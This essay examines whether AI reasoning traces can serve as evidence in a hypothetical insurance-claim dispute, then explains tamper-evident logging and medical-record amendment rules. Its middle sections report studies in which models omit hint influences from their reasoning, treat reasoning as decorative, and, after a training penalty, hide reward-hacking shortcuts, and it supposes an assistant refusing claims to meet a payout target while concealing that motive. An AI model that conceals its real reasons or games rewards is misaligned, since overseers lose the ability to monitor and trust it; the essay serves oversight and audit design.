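The gap for the professor hint probably arises because the phrase search counted any mention of a professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. The choice of method greatly affects how strong the evidence from a clean trace is. In the insurer's case, a clean trace would lower the chance of wrongdoing to 5.0% if the telltale sentence appeared in 53.9% of wrongful refusals, and to 0.3% if it appeared in 97.3% of them.

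The earlier-conversation hint is the closest to a problem the insurer could realistically face. A claim file might contain a note that the assistant had already refused the claim. If the assistant behaved like the models in Young's test, the note could lead it to refuse again, and it would usually give some other explanation in its reasoning.

Young measured a faithfulness score of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. A faithfulness score therefore depends on the test as well as the model, so we can't assume it would be the same for insurance claims.

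Even so, a simple keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and zero. A regulator who had only that model's refusal letters would miss an influence that its reasoning usually mentions.

### Planting errors in the reasoning

A second kind of test checks whether a model's answer depends on its written steps. *Auditing Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness for Trustworthy AI* (Saffarini, 2026) applied it to eleven models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5. Each model worked through 30 problems. Saffarini then damaged its reasoning in four ways: adding an arithmetic error, reversing a piece of logic, inserting a false fact and removing a step. The model had to give two answers, one that followed from the damaged reasoning and one worked out from scratch.

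By this measure, the written steps drove the answer in 56.1% of the 1,320 trials. The newest models scored 67% to 69%, older ones 50% to 59%, and the smallest 35% to 42%. Saffarini presumably altered steps in the models' visible replies, since outsiders cannot read any hidden reasoning these closed models produce, and hidden reasoning might score differently.

Newer models may not keep getting easier to check. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), an OpenAI study, examined how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning and how well they control what their reasoning contains. Better initial training and some design changes improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text written by other models could increase the second. A model that follows its written steps when it needs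 them can still need them less often. Pachocki expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

### When the answer survives an edit

Suppose the regulator discovers that a claims handler deleted "The damage looks like a covered burst pipe" from entry two before the assistant wrote its refusal. The insurer restores the sentence in a copy of the trace and runs the claim again. The assistant still refuses the claim, and the insurer argues that the deletion did no harm.

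The repeated refusal has at least two possible explanations. The assistant may have recovered from the deletion by rereading the claim form and working out the missing point again, as most models did after von Recum and colleagues' edits. Or it may never have relied on entry two, in which case the original wording would not explain the refusal either. The trace is a useful guide to the decision only under the first explanation, but the refusal letter would be the same under both.

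Saffarini's *Decorative Chain-of-Thought* tries to isolate the second explanation using the same trials. It calls reasoning decorative if the model keeps its answer after someone plants an error in the reasoning, even though it can repeat the faulty reasoning on request. About a fifth of trials met this definition. Since the model could repeat the error, it probably took in the changed text, but it might have corrected the error without saying so.

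Saffarini also asked the models whether a damaged trace contained an error. They found it only 4.1% of the time with a hint and 1.5% without one, which makes deliberate correction look less likely. But a model can reject a passage without being able to identify it as wrong, much as Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes ignored inserted text that it claimed as its own. Apparent detection rose above 95% when the reasoning followed a rigid "Step 1, Step 2, Step 3" template, because models could find the error by matching pieces of text.

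*When Chains of Thought Don't Matter* changes the model's activations instead of the words in the trace. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) gave a small model a question with its reasoning, then replaced the activations for the reasoning with those from a run without reasoning. The answer depended on the reasoning if this lowered the answer's probability more than a similar change elsewhere in the text did. On a scale where zero means no dependence, two general-knowledge questions scored zero, and two of three logic problems scored 0.37 and 0.56.

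The test used eight questions and a model with half a billion parameters, tiny by current standards, so it cannot support the paper's broader claim that reasoning is frequently decorative. It does suggest that the kind of question matters, which makes sense if a model can recall a fact directly but has to work through a logic problem.

If the insurer runs its own model, the regulator could use a simpler version of this idea. It could read what the assistant wrote after the changed passage, since a line such as "wait, the form says the pipe burst overnight" would suggest that the assistant had recovered. It could also run the claim several times without reasoning. If the assistant refused just as often, the regulator would have little reason to treat entry two as the cause of the refusal.

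None of this would excuse the handler, because a sentence can reveal something about a decision without affecting it. If the assistant mentions the payout target far more often in wrongful refusals than in proper ones, the sentence is useful evidence even if deleting it never changes an answer. The insurer's rerun can show at most that the edit did not affect the assistant, and the edit could still have misled the regulator.

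### Training a model to write differently

An insurer could keep the payout target out of its records by training the assistant not to mention it, without editing any traces. The model would then leave the target out of every trace it wrote, and there would be no suppressed original to find, as there might be if someone had edited a particular record. Hashes, signatures and seals would correctly show that nobody had altered the text.

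Google learned what such training can do when it mistakenly applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning during a training run, as *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a set of forum comments.

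During the run, language about shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate. This comparison is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to leave shortcuts unmentioned, although the run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

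Training can make a clean trace much weaker evidence that the model took no shortcut. If one solution in ten involved a shortcut, and the model mentioned shortcuts in 2% of honest solutions, a solution with a clean trace would have had a 1.3% chance of involving a shortcut at the start of training and a 4.0% chance by the end. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have seen an improvement.

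Google cites this result as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. But avoiding such penalties may not be enough. Young cites Chen and colleagues, who found that when training rewarded only the final answer and a model learned to exploit hints, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

An operator could also tell the assistant never to mention payout targets. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at controlling its reasoning than any current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test did not yet exist. An instruction is easier to detect than training because a complete log would include the instruction. To detect training, the regulator would need to know which version of the model the insurer used, who had trained it further, and whether that training had rewarded or penalised the reasoning. The regulator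 could also repeat hint tests on each new version if it had access to the raw traces.

### Whether unfaithful traces are worth protecting

If models often leave their real reasons out of their traces, an insurer might object that a tamper-evident log only preserves misleading text at great expense. The log might even do harm, because a regulator who learns that a trace has passed every integrity check may believe its contents more readily, although those checks can't show whether the trace gives the model's real reasons.

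The usual reply is that nobody can discover unfaithfulness without intact traces. Suppose the regulator runs the same claim twice, once with a note about the payout target and once without it. The assistant refuses the claim only when the note is present, but the trace contains no mention of the note. If the insurer could have deleted the mention, the regulator cannot tell whether the model's reasoning was unfaithful or the insurer altered the trace. Young's figures also depend on having saved each model's reasoning as the model wrote it.

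This reply is sound, but it doesn't show that every insurer must protect the trace of every claim, because researchers can measure faithfulness on a few thousand protected test runs. The case for protecting ordinary traces has to rest on their value as evidence in actual disputes.

Reasoning traces can be quite useful as evidence without being fully faithful. Young describes an argument by Baker and colleagues that reasoning may be useful for monitoring even if it does not mirror what happens inside the model, as long as it correlates with the behaviour people want to detect. For example, the telltale sentence was missing from 40% of wrongful refusals, yet its absence still lowered the estimated chance of wrongdoing by more than half.

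The objection is stronger when traces are less faithful. If a sentence appears in 60% of wrongful refusals, preventing the insurer from deleting it lowers the figure for a clean trace by 5.3 percentage points, from 9.6% to 4.3%. If the sentence appears in only 15%, the figure falls by about 1.3 points. An insurer whose model was that unfaithful might do more good by spending the money on a record of what the assistant did. But the regulator would need some intact traces to establish that the model was that unfaithful, and most of the models in Young's study were more faithful than that.

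### What actions and outputs add

If a trace includes a claim that the assistant checked the policy, the regulator can compare it with the policy database's own access records, which show whether and when the assistant opened the policy. If there was no access before the refusal, the regulator has caught a false statement without having to settle how faithful the model's traces usually are.

Such a record can outweigh a clean trace. Suppose the assistant skips the lookup in half of wrongful refusals and 5% of proper ones, whether or not the telltale sentence appears. Among the 922 refusals with clean, unedited traces, 20 of the 40 wrongful ones and about 44 of the 882 proper ones would lack a lookup. A missing lookup would therefore raise the chance that such a refusal was wrongful from 4.3% to about 31%. The record is most useful if another company runs the database.

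Outputs are also evidence. The policyholder has the refusal letter, so the insurer cannot quietly reword it. That makes the letter a reliable record of what the assistant decided and what reason it gave, though Young's results suggest that it will often leave out an influence that the reasoning mentions. Comparing many outputs can reveal more than reading a single letter. If the assistant refuses similar claims much more often in the last week of each month, the payout target becomes a plausible explanation even if no trace mentions it. In Google's training run, too, the solutions showed signs of more shortcuts while the reasoning mentioned them less.

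Actions rarely reveal the assistant's reasons. It could do the same lookup and send the same letter whether it refused a claim to meet a payout target or because the policy had expired. For some steps, the operator can remove this doubt by producing the result directly from the written reasoning. Young cites a system by Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a question into a program, and the computer runs the program to get the answer. The insurer could check policy dates this way, and the log would contain the program that produced the result. It is harder to write a program that judges whether a leak was sudden or gradual, so the regulator would still need the assistant's own account of that judgement, along with the photographs and reports it had read.

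## How tamper-evident logs work

A policy database's access records or an assistant's reasoning can help the regulator only if nobody could have secretly rewritten them. Engineers have developed protections against such rewriting in stages, each stopping an attack that the previous one allowed.

Suppose the insurer's log of the disputed claim has grown to eight entries:

1. The assistant reads the claim.
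2. It reasons that the damage looks like a covered burst pipe.
3. It looks up the policy.
4. It refuses the claim.
5. The software sends the refusal letter.
6. The policyholder complains.
7. A claims handler adds a note.
8. A reviewer upholds the refusal.

### A chain of hashes

In a hash chain, the software computes each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint. If H is the hash function and | means joining two pieces of text end to end, then:

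```
h1 = H(entry 1)
h2 = H(entry 2 | h1)
hn = H(entry n | h(n-1))
```

The last fingerprint, h8, depends on all eight entries. If the handler rewords entry two, h2 no longer matches it, and correcting h2 changes every fingerprint after it.

A hash is computed from exact bytes, so two programs that store the same entry with its fields in a different order will get different hashes, and a log that nobody has tampered with could fail the check. Designers therefore prescribe one exact way to write each entry. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed logging format for AI agents, requires a standardised form of JSON, a common text format for data. Bindschaedler and colleagues chose a binary format for their Agent Flight Recorder because programs can write numbers and accented letters differently in JSON.

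A hash chain contains no secret, so an administrator who rewords entry two can recompute h2 to h8, as in the earlier example.

### Keys that the machine destroys

One way to stop this is to use a message authentication code (MAC), which is a fingerprint computed from a text and a secret key. Nobody can forge a MAC without the key. But if the log server always used the same key, an intruder could find it there and forge every MAC.

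Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, solve this by changing the key after every entry. The log server and a trusted machine elsewhere, perhaps at the regulator, start with the same key, A1. For each entry, the server does four things:

1. It computes the next fingerprint in the chain, hn.
2. It computes a code from that fingerprint and the current key: Zn = MAC(An, hn).
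3. It computes the next key by hashing the current one: A(n+1) = H(An).
4. It permanently erases An.

Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so an intruder who breaks in after entry six finds A7 but cannot work out A2. The intruder can reword entry two and recompute the chain, but cannot produce the matching code without A2. The trusted machine still has A1, so it can compute every later key and check every code.

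Ma and Tsudik identified two attacks that this design allows. In the first, called truncation, an intruder deletes the last few entries, and the codes on the remaining entries stay valid.

The second attack works when an outside reader without the keys checks the log by sending only the latest fingerprint and code to the trusted machine. The intruder can reword entry two, recompute the chain, and use the current key to write valid codes for entries seven and eight. The latest code passes, so the reader trusts an altered log. The trusted machine can detect the mismatch at entry two only if it receives the whole log and checks every code.

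Ma and Tsudik propose combining all the codes into one running code and erasing the individual ones. To remove entry six, the intruder would have to remove its contribution from the running code, which requires that entry's erased code. They also propose a way for readers to check the log without asking the trusted machine.

Both designs depend on the server erasing its old keys. An insurer that has controlled the server since the first entry could keep a copy of A1 and rewrite the whole log later.

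Schneier and Kelsey note that the scheme is unnecessary if the server has a fast, reliable connection to the trusted machine. The server could then send each entry there as soon as it was written, and an intruder could not alter the trusted copy.

### A tree of hashes

Sending everything to the regulator would expose a lot of private information, and checking a hash chain can too. To confirm that entry two belongs to the chain ending in h8, the regulator needs every later entry. If the insurer kept one log for all its claims, those entries would include other people's claims.

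Crosby and Wallach replaced the chain with a Merkle tree, in which software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left. In a log of 80 million events, proving that one event was present took about 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes for a hash chain.

The version set out by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* uses two formulas:

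```
hash of an entry:  H(0 | entry)
hash of a pair:    H(1 | left hash | right hash)
```

The 0 and 1 prevent someone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry. The insurer's eight entries produce this tree, where L2 is the hash of entry two and P12 is the hash of L1 and L2:

```
                      Root
               /               \
          Q1234                 Q5678
         /     \               /     \
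      P12       P34         P56       P78
      / \       / \         / \       / \
    L1   L2   L3   L4     L5   L6   L7   L8
```

The regulator already has the root. The insurer hands over entry two and three hashes: L1, P34 and Q5678. The regulator then computes:

```
L2    = H(0 | entry 2)
P12   = H(1 | L1 | L2)
Q1234 = H(1 | P12 | P34)
Root  = H(1 | Q1234 | Q5678)
```

If the result matches the root, the second entry in the log is exactly the text the insurer supplied. To substitute a reworded version, the insurer would have to find another text with the same hash, which nobody knows how to do for SHA-256. The regulator does not see the other seven entries.

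Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a log for AI agents on personal computers in which the proof that one of 10,000 entries is present takes 448 bytes, or 14 hashes of 32 bytes each.

However, this proof covers only one version of the log. The insurer could reword entry two, build a new tree and present the new root as if it were the only one.

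### Proving that a log has only grown

To rule that out, the regulator needs an earlier root and proof that the current log extends it. If the regulator received the root Q1234 on the day of the refusal, when the log had four entries, the insurer now has to send only Q5678. The regulator computes H(1 | old root | Q5678), and if this matches the new root, the first four entries have not changed.

The calculation is longer if the old root doesn't appear in the new tree. After three entries, the root was H(1 | P12 | L3). The insurer sends P12, L3, L4 and Q5678. The regulator uses the first two to rebuild the old root and all four to rebuild the new one:

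```
Old root = H(1 | P12 | L3)

P34      = H(1 | L3 | L4)
Q1234    = H(1 | P12 | P34)
New root = H(1 | Q1234 | Q5678)
```

Both results must match the roots that the regulator holds. Since P12 and L3 appear in both calculations, the first three entries must be the same in both logs. Laurie and colleagues call this a consistency proof. It needs at most four hashes for a log of eight entries and at most 21 for a log of a million.

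An insurer could still keep two logs. It might show the policyholder's lawyer the original entry two and show the regulator a version that describes the damage as doubtful. If it extends each log properly, both will get valid proofs whenever they ask. Engineers call this equivocation, or a fork.

The lawyer and the regulator can discover the fork by comparing roots. If the insurer signed two different roots for logs of the same length, the signatures prove that it kept two histories. The insurer also cannot produce a consistency proof between the two versions, so to hide the fork, it has to keep the lawyer and the regulator from comparing roots for as long as the logs exist.

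Crosby and Wallach therefore require anyone who adds an entry to immediately send the new root to the auditors, who must compare the roots they receive. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that logging machines record each other's latest fingerprints. If several insurers did this, an insurer that wanted to rewrite its own log would also need to change its competitors' logs.

### Certificate Transparency and outside witnesses

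Laurie and colleagues wrote their rules for Certificate Transparency, which applies these methods to the web. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate confirming that the site belongs to the bank. If a company that issues certificates gives one to an impostor, they can pose as the bank. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs built as Merkle trees, where the bank can look for any it did not request.

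Laurie and colleagues admit that a dishonest log could show different people different histories, and conclude that users have to trust the logs. The original plan was for browsers to compare roots with each other. The 2023 Educated Guesswork blog article *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* explains that no browser appears to have implemented this, partly because browsers have no easy way to find each other. Asking a log for proof that it contains a certificate would also reveal which site the user was visiting.

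Browsers instead accept a signed promise that a log will soon add the certificate. In 2023, Chrome required promises from at least two approved logs, so an impostor would have needed help from a dishonest certificate company and two dishonest logs. Chrome also checked a small sample of promises against Google's records. These checks could catch a missing certificate after the browser had accepted it, but users had to trust Google to do them.

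A witness compares roots for everyone. It stores the last root it saw from a log and signs a new one only after checking a proof that the two are consistent. If readers accept only roots that several witnesses have signed, an operator cannot maintain two histories unless enough witnesses are dishonest. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* lists witnesses that the company runs as a courtesy to developers of such logs. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Westerbaan, Valenta and Valsorda, 2026) proposes building public logging into the certificate itself. A certificate would then include outside signatures and proof that the log contains it, so the browser would no longer have to rely on a promise that it will be logged.

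Witnesses would suit the insurer because they can do their job with only roots and proofs, without seeing the claims. The regulator and a consumer group could each run a witness. The refusal letter could include the entries about the claim, proof that they are in the log, and a root signed by both witnesses.

But a claims log would lack one of Certificate Transparency's main protections, which is that anyone can read the logs. The bank can find a false certificate because the logs are public, whereas an insurer has to keep most of its entries private. If entry two had been false from the start, witnesses could still confirm that it had never changed, and nobody might notice that it was false. The policyholder is one of the few outsiders who could notice, and only if the insurer discloses the entry.

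Outside logs can also close. Aas (2025) announced in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* that Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates, would shut down its older logs on 28 February 2026. A closure matters more for insurance disputes, which can last for years, than for certificates, which expire. The policyholder should therefore keep a copy of the signed root and the proof.

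### The Agent Flight Recorder

The Agent Flight Recorder, which Bindschaedler and colleagues described in September 2026, combines a hash chain, Merkle trees and public fingerprints. It records each action that an agent takes through a tool, including any rule checks, human approval, result and documents the agent had read. In the main tests, it built a Merkle tree after every 100 events. It then combined the tree's root, Mt, with the fingerprint of the previous batch:

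```
Rt = H(Mt | R(t-1))
```

The recorder publishes the 32-byte value Rt on a public blockchain, but the contents of the events stay private. If someone deletes a whole batch, the next published record still refers to it.

The researchers assume that an attacker takes over the agent's machine and then edits, deletes or reorders earlier entries, or shows different people different versions of the log. To detect this, investigators need something the attacker could not change, such as the published fingerprints or a copy of the log on another machine.

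The researchers tested reordering as well as the edits, deletions and rival histories described earlier. The table shows the percentage of attacks each level of protection detected.

| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and trees | Published fingerprints added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
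| Show two histories | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The mathematics predicts these results, so they mainly confirm that the software works as designed. They also depend on the investigator having the original fingerprints.

The full system took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. The researchers describe this as the added overhead, but they measured about 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. The full system therefore added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes, including the overhead of a more detailed event format. Closing a batch could take about 30 milliseconds, mostly to prepare and sign the message to the blockchain, though software could do this in the background.

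Publishing fingerprints for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. These estimates apply an assumed price to computing work measured on a test network. At the cheaper rate, an insurer that published a fingerprint every hour would pay about $20 a year, however few claims it handled. A fixed schedule would also make it easier to notice when an operator delays publication, which gives the operator more time to rewrite recent entries.

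In most of the tests, a program generated up to 10,000 synthetic tool calls at a time. The real data came from five runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent, and contained only 38 events, none of which involved human approval or delegation to another agent. The researchers used these runs only to measure speed, and the recorder was faster on them than on the synthetic events.

The recorder also made evidence easier to find. In one simulated incident, a text search of the plain log for rule checks returned 79 matches, only one of which was relevant, while a search of the recorder's labelled fields returned only the relevant one. But the researchers wrote both the incident and the questions. They also didn't compare the recorder with a timestamping service or a witnessed log, so the results don't show that the insurer needs a blockchain.

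### Simpler logs and draft standards

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) presents a small program that uses only a hash chain and needs no outside service. It took about 22 microseconds per event and could check 100,000 events in 1.2 seconds. In 2,000 random trials, it detected every edit, deletion, insertion and reordering. The trials presumably never deleted the last entry, because a hash chain alone would not detect that.

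Nakrani acknowledges that someone who controls the storage could recompute the whole chain. AuditWeave could protect the insurer from accidents and careless edits, but a regulator who distrusts the insurer would also want a fingerprint kept outside the insurer's control. AuditWeave's most useful feature for an investigation is that each entry links to its evidence, so a reviewer can trace a refusal back to the policy and the claim form. These links show what the software listed as evidence, which may differ from what influenced the model.

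Sharif's format also uses a hash chain, with optional signatures. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) lists it as an individual's draft, which means it is not an approved standard. Each session should end with a closing record that contains the number of entries and a combined hash of the chain. If the insurer deposited that hash with an outsider, the insurer could not later remove entries from the end of the log unnoticed.

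An insurer could still delete the last entries and claim that the assistant had crashed. When a session ends without a closing record, the draft recommends that monitoring software write a substitute. The regulator would need other evidence, such as the refusal letter, to disprove the insurer's claim.

In August 2026, Sharif added stricter rules about when to write records and who should write them. A high-risk system must record the decision to allow an action before changing anything outside itself, and then record the result. If an outside authority has vouched for the agent's identity, the draft recommends that a separate program write the records and sign them with its own key. The IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), another draft, also has the log's operator sign the entries so that the agent cannot forge them. Both approaches protect the log from the assistant, but it would be protected from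 the insurer only if someone else ran the recording program.

Ownership is also a problem for Zhang's log. Zhang wants people to have a complete record of what AI agents do on their computers, but the log isn't designed to resist attackers with full control of the machine, who could rebuild the tree. The owner of a personal computer usually has that control. The log could help the owner find out what an agent did, but an opponent in a dispute would have little reason to trust it without an outside copy of the root.

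### False entries and missing events

Schneier and Kelsey point out that nothing can protect entries written after an attacker takes over the logging machine. If an intruder took over the insurer's server after entry three, a false entry four would receive a valid hash and a place in the tree, and witnesses would sign the new root. The regulator could still trust that the first three entries had not changed, but would have to find out when the break-in happened, and might not be able to tell from the log.

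Unlogged events also remain a problem. The Flight Recorder's fingerprints reveal when a batch is missing, but not when an event was never added to a batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals.

They suggest a partial remedy for future versions. The insurer could route every tool call through a program running on secure hardware. The hardware would sign a fingerprint of that program, and the regulator could compare it with the fingerprint of a published version to confirm that the insurer had not installed a version that skips events. This would not cover actions that bypassed the program, and a stolen hardware key would defeat it.

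The insurer could also record everything correctly and later lose the text. A published fingerprint would then prove that a log had existed, but nobody could recover the text from it. The rules would have to specify how long the insurer must keep the text and what the regulator may conclude if it is missing.

### Whether the log should contain the reasoning

The Flight Recorder leaves out the model's reasoning. The weakest reason Bindschaedler and colleagues give for this is that traces vary between models and versions. A hash works on any text, and the regulator wants to know what one model wrote on one occasion, even if the next version would write something different.

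Privacy is a better reason, but the recorder can already protect private material. It encrypts each event with a separate key and keeps only a hash in the log. The operator can give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest. The recorder could treat reasoning the same way.

A provider's contract may forbid an operator from keeping the text at all. An insurer that runs a downloadable model would not usually face this problem.

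Leaving out the reasoning also makes some of the recorder's own goals harder to achieve. In one of the researchers' examples, an instruction planted in a document passes through several steps of reasoning before causing a harmful action. The recorder shows which documents the agent read, but an investigator might need the reasoning to tell which one the agent followed. In the insurer's dispute, the log would show the policy lookup and the refusal but omit entry two, which recorded that the assistant first thought the damage was covered.

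An action log may be enough for routine tasks that nobody is likely to dispute, especially if the model's reasoning is a poor guide to its behaviour. The case for keeping the reasoning is stronger when a model refuses an insurance claim, because that decision depends on judgement and can cost someone a great deal.

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), the draft format mentioned earlier for signing a whole conversation as one record, includes the reasoning in that record. If a provider returns only encrypted reasoning, the record can contain that and leave the readable field empty. The disadvantage is that anyone who needs the record to check an action may also receive the reasoning, unless it is encrypted.

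Sharif's draft bans raw inputs and outputs from the log but allows a hash of the reasoning. An operator that needs the text must keep it in a separate system with its own access controls. This seems the better arrangement for the claims assistant, because the insurer can restrict who reads the reasoning but cannot reword it unnoticed, as long as an outsider holds a fingerprint of the log.

A plain hash can reveal a short or predictable text, however. Someone who saw the hash of "The policy had expired" could confirm a guess by hashing that sentence. The draft states that nobody can recover the original data from its hashes, but this is safe to assume only when the text is hard to guess. The insurer can prevent guessing by adding a long random value, r, before hashing:

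```
c = H(r | reasoning)
```

The insurer puts c in the log and stores r with the reasoning. In a dispute, it gives r and the reasoning to the regulator, who recomputes c. Cryptographers call c a commitment because it fixes the reasoning without revealing it.

The draft makes the reasoning hash optional. A regulator should require it for every decision, because otherwise the insurer could omit the hash wherever it might want to change the reasoning later. A single hash should also cover the whole trace. If the insurer hashed each sentence separately, it could disclose "This looks like a burst pipe" and withhold the doubts that followed.

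With a closed model, the insurer never has the readable reasoning, so it can commit only to the sealed trace or the summary. The provider could instead compute c and send it with each response for the insurer to enter in the log. If the regulator later ordered the provider to disclose the reasoning, the regulator could check the text against c. Neither company could then substitute a different version, whereas with a seal alone, the regulator has to trust the provider's own check. But the provider would have to keep r and be able to recover the reasoning for as long as a dispute might arise. The regulator would also still have to trust the provider's word that the model wrote the text.

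## How health records are corrected

A fingerprint held by an outsider can preserve the original wording of entry two, but that wording may still be wrong. Hospitals have the same problem with medical notes. The next doctor uses a note to treat the patient, and it may later become evidence in a complaint, so people need a way to correct it without hiding what it used to say. The US has a detailed federal procedure for such corrections, which the insurer could adapt for its claims assistant.

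### A patient asks for an amendment

The procedure is part of the privacy rules under HIPAA, a US health law, and applies to health insurers and most hospitals and doctors. It appears in section 164.526 of the Code of Federal Regulations (*45 CFR Subtitle A*, 2020).

Suppose a patient reads a hospital note saying that they smoke 20 cigarettes a day, although they gave up years ago, and asks the hospital to amend it. The hospital can require a written request with a reason, provided it has told patients in advance about this requirement. It has 60 days from receiving the request to act. It can extend this once, by up to 30 days, if it writes to the patient within the first 60 days to explain the delay and give a completion date. For a request received on 1 March, the deadline would be 30 April, or 30 May with the full extension.

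The hospital can refuse on any of four grounds:

- it did not create the information, unless the patient has a reasonable basis for believing that the originator is no longer available to amend it;
- the information is outside the "designated record set", which broadly means the records that the hospital uses to make decisions about patients;
- the patient has no right to inspect the information;
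- the information is already accurate and complete.

If the hospital accepts the request, it must at least identify the affected records and attach the amendment or a link to it. It must tell the patient and ask who else needs to know. It must then make reasonable efforts to send the amendment to those people, and to anyone else it knows has the original information and might rely on it to the patient's disadvantage. Another hospital that receives the amendment must also amend its own records.

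The hospital can comply by attaching a correction and leaving the original sentence unchanged. But the section does not expressly forbid overwriting that sentence, so preserving the original requires another rule.

If the hospital refuses, it must give its reason in plain language and explain how to complain to the hospital or to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The patient can then submit a statement of disagreement, which the hospital may limit to a reasonable length. The hospital can write a rebuttal but must give the patient a copy. It attaches or links the original request, the refusal, the patient's statement and any rebuttal to the disputed record.

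Whenever the hospital later discloses the disputed information, it must include the attached documents or an accurate summary of them. If the patient did not write a statement, the hospital can disclose the information alone unless the patient asks it to include the correction request and the refusal. If a standard electronic form has no room for the documents, the hospital can send them separately.

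The details above come from the 2020 edition. The section was still in force under the same title in June 2026, according to *Privacy of Individually Identifiable Health Information* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition. HHS has since announced changes to the privacy rules. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) reports that hospitals will have to answer requests to see records within 15 days instead of 30, with one possible 30-day extension, and that they have 240 days from the rule's publication to comply. Anyone relying on the amendment deadlines should check them against the new rule. If those deadlines have not changed, a patient could see a mistake within 15 days of asking for the record and then wait up to 90 days for an answer about correcting it.

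### A clinician changes their own note

Clinicians also change notes without a request from the patient. A late entry records something the clinician should have written down at the time. An addendum adds information to a finished note, such as a new test result. A correction fixes a mistake, such as "left knee" instead of "right knee". A patient's request needs a decision because someone other than the author is claiming that the note is wrong, whereas a clinician who adds an addendum is already responsible for the note.

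In 2007, the research organisation RTI International published 14 recommendations for preventing fraud in electronic health records. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Not All Recommended Fraud Safeguards Have Been Implemented in Hospital EHR Technology* (2013) lists them. One was that once a clinician has signed a document, the system should keep the original and track later changes as amendments instead of overwriting it.

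A reasoning trace has no equivalent draft stage, because the model builds on each sentence immediately. The insurer could treat an entry as signed when the software logs it. A handler could still correct the live trace, as long as the log kept both versions.

RTI also recommended that a system record how a note was entered, such as by typing or copying and pasting, and who the original author was when one person enters a note for another. A trace needs the same information so that if a handler types a sentence into entry two, the log does not attribute it to the assistant.

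### The record and its audit log

A medical record contains what clinicians wrote about a patient, and a separate audit log shows who opened or changed the record and when. In the smoking example, the record would contain the note and the linked amendment, and the audit log would identify the employee who attached the amendment. Someone who can change both the record and the log could rewrite the note and remove the evidence of the change.

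In 2013, many hospitals could do this. The Office of Inspector General, which investigates fraud and waste in HHS programmes, sent a questionnaire to 864 hospitals between October 2012 and January 2013. All had received federal payments for using certified electronic records, and 95% replied.

| What the hospital could do to its own audit log | Share of hospitals |
|---|---|
| Delete it | 44% |
| Disable it | 33% |
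| Edit it | 11% |

The hospitals said they restricted these powers to certain people, such as system administrators or the software's vendor. One vendor told the investigators that any programmer could delete the log. Only 61% of hospitals had a log that recorded when someone disabled it. In many of the others, an employee could presumably have switched the log off, changed a note and switched the log back on without leaving an entry.

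The investigators did not verify the hospitals' answers, and some hospitals may have misunderstood their own software. All four vendors the investigators interviewed said that nobody could disable the logs in their products, although one added that a programmer could. The survey is also more than a decade old, so its percentages do not describe hospitals today.

Its findings about who checked the logs may be more useful to the insurer's regulator. Although 95% of hospitals said they analysed their audit logs, the eight that the investigators visited looked for privacy breaches, such as an employee reading a celebrity's record, and not for fraud. Most hospitals let some outsiders, such as insurers or auditors, see patient records, but 96% of those hospitals did not let them see the audit log. If a hospital had secretly changed a note, usually only the hospital could have noticed, so the log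 would not have been tamper-evident to a patient or a court.

### What certified record systems must do now

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, certifies software for health records. The surveyed hospitals had to use systems that met its 2011 criteria. From October 2013, stricter criteria required an audit log that was on by default and that users could not alter or delete. Authorised users could still switch it off. The log also had to show when someone changed a record and point to the record's earlier state.

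The current criteria include one called "auditable events and tamper-resistance" and others for audit reports and amendments. According to ONC's *Overview and Key Dates* (2024), three of the criteria for auditing rely on synchronised clocks. In a dispute, accurate clocks can establish whether someone changed a note before or after a complaint.

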